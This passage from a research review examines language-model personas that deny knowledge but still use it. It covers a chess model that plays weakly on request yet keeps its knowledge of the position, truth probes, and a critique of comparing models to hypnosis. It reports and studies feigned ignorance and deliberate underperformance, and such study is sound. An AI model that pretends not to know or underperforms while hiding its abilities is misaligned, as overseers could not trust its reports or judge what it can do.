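A persona can also deny knowledge that still affects its answers. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?*, told personas that they had never heard of certain obscure products and organizations. Each of two models was asked 96 questions about 24 real items, and the personas never claimed to know any of them. In a larger experiment with five models, personas with the same instruction used a seven-point scale to rate real items and invented ones with similar names, such as psyllium husk and "Psyllyer humb". Real items with a good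 record scored 0.32 points higher than their invented counterparts.

The real names may simply have looked more genuine. But on questions about documented hazards, such as whether a chemical was safe at home, the personas rated real items with a bad record 0.36 points below the invented ones. That is hard to explain by familiarity alone, although a name can also suggest danger. Lee and colleagues separated the hazard questions only after seeing the overall results, so this finding is more tentative. The gaps are small compared with those of expert personas, which rated items with good records at least 2.8 points above those with bad ones.

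### Whether the ability is lost or unused

A model that plays badly on request may have lost access to the information it needs, or may have it and not act on it. Chess makes these cases easier to tell apart because a computer can identify the best move. *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) studied Maia-2, a model trained to predict the moves of human players at 11 skill levels. Maia-2 is not a language model, and it receives the skill level as a setting instead of a written persona.

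They selected positions in which Maia-2 blundered at the lowest skill setting but found the best move at the highest. They then trained probes to detect 172 features of a position, such as a threat to a particular piece. Average accuracy was about 96% and hardly varied with the skill setting, so Maia-2 still represented threats at the lowest setting even when it failed to answer them.

Next, the team tried to recover the stronger moves without retraining the layers that represent the position. The table gives the share of best moves at the lowest skill levels.

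| Change to the model | Best moves |
|---|---|
| None | 14.4% |
| Amplify random features | 16.3% |
| Amplify features linked to the relevant threat or pattern | 42.7% |
| Retrain the output layer on the highest setting only | 80.0% |
| Retrain the output layer on all settings | 82.8% |

The fourth result is the most informative. An output layer trained only on a strong player's activations also worked on a weak player's, so the weak player's activations must have contained most of what the layer needed. The figure probably overstates general chess ability, because Jiao and colleagues trained a separate output layer for each kind of threat or pattern, using positions where noticing it was the key to the right move. On other positions, these layers usually did worse than the original.

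Low skill in Maia-2 therefore mostly leaves knowledge unused. Jiao and colleagues caution that their results do not show deliberate concealment or that language models work the same way. Evidence from language models does suggest that they also retain knowledge their personas should lack. Zhang's characters used what they were not supposed to understand, and the best truth probe of von Klinski and colleagues still separated facts from a persona's false claims. A closer test would retrain only the output layer of a language model while it played a novice.

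### Pretending, realizing and selecting

Researchers disagree about how to describe a model in character. Murray Shanahan and colleagues proposed in 2023 that a chatbot's behaviour is best understood as role play. On that view, a model can say something false in character without representing it as true, just as an actor can say a line without believing it. The leaks Zhang found fit this description, since the model's performance draws on knowledge the character is supposed to lack.

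The philosopher David Chalmers (2025) distinguishes pretending to be a character from realizing one. In terms of processing, this is the difference between producing a character's lines and having internal states that function as the character's beliefs and goals. By that standard, most of Zhang's open models only pretended not to understand Spanish, because the meaning of the Spanish still affected what their characters said and where they searched. The steered models of Lu and colleagues come closer to realizing a character in one respect, because changing an internal state affected both who they claimed to be and how they handled requests. A model may therefore realize some of a character's traits and pretend to have others.

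Marks and colleagues (2026) propose that models select personas. In their account, models first learn to imitate many kinds of character from text, and later training makes one of them, the assistant, the default. Lu and colleagues found some evidence for this when they used the axis from finished assistants to steer versions of the models that had not yet had assistant training. Steering towards the assistant end made these versions write more often as therapists, consultants and other helpful people, so the assistant apparently inherits much from human characters that the model already knew. However, selecting another persona does not completely replace the assistant, because the personas that Danilov and colleagues studied kept parts of it.

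### Hypnosis as a comparison for language models

In their review *Automatic minds*, Riva, Wiederhold and Mantovani (2025) argue that language models and hypnotized people both complete patterns automatically, with little monitoring of their own errors, and let the immediate context override what they know. They liken a prompt to a suggestion, and a model's confident falsehoods to the false memories that people can form under hypnosis. They say that the parallel is functional and that the underlying systems differ profoundly.

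The evidence on hypnosis supports only part of this argument. Its claim about automatic processing rests on reports that Stroop interference rises under hypnosis. But a specific suggestion that the words are meaningless usually lowers interference, and a theory of hypnotic suggestion has to explain that. The argument also relies on Egner and colleagues for increased interference, although in their experiment the induction changed neither speed nor accuracy in the scanner.

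Riva and colleagues also use cold control theory to support the idea of weakened monitoring. But in that theory, people carry out an intention in the ordinary way and are only unaware of intending it. Munoz Musat and colleagues similarly attributed one woman's hypnotically suggested deafness to active cognitive control. Neither account fits well with the idea that the mind merely completes patterns.

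The claim about context is better supported for language models. Lampinen and colleagues found that a long conversation in character reversed a truth probe's results, and in Zhang's tests a new layout alone made one model reveal what its character could not have heard. But Riva and colleagues overstate the claim when they say that models lack stable knowledge independent of context, because facts remained detectable under short persona prompts. The evidence for their claim about monitoring is mixed. Many of the models Zhang tested could state what a character was unable to hear but then ignored it. Extra reasoning rarely helped the open models, but it cut Claude Sonnet 5.5's net use of speech that its character did not understand from 26 points to 3.

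The comparison is also too broad to show what a persona prompt does. It likens hypnosis to language models in general, with or without a persona, whereas experiments on suggestion compare the same person with and without the suggestion. The review does suggest one test that could be run on the same model with and without a persona prompt, which is to look for signs of conflict when a model's instructions and its other tendencies disagree. These signs include delayed responses like those in the Stroop task. Delay is a poor measure for a standard language model, which does roughly the same amount of computation for each token whether or not there is a conflict. Researchers would have to look for conflict in the model's activations, or in how much reasoning it writes before it answers.
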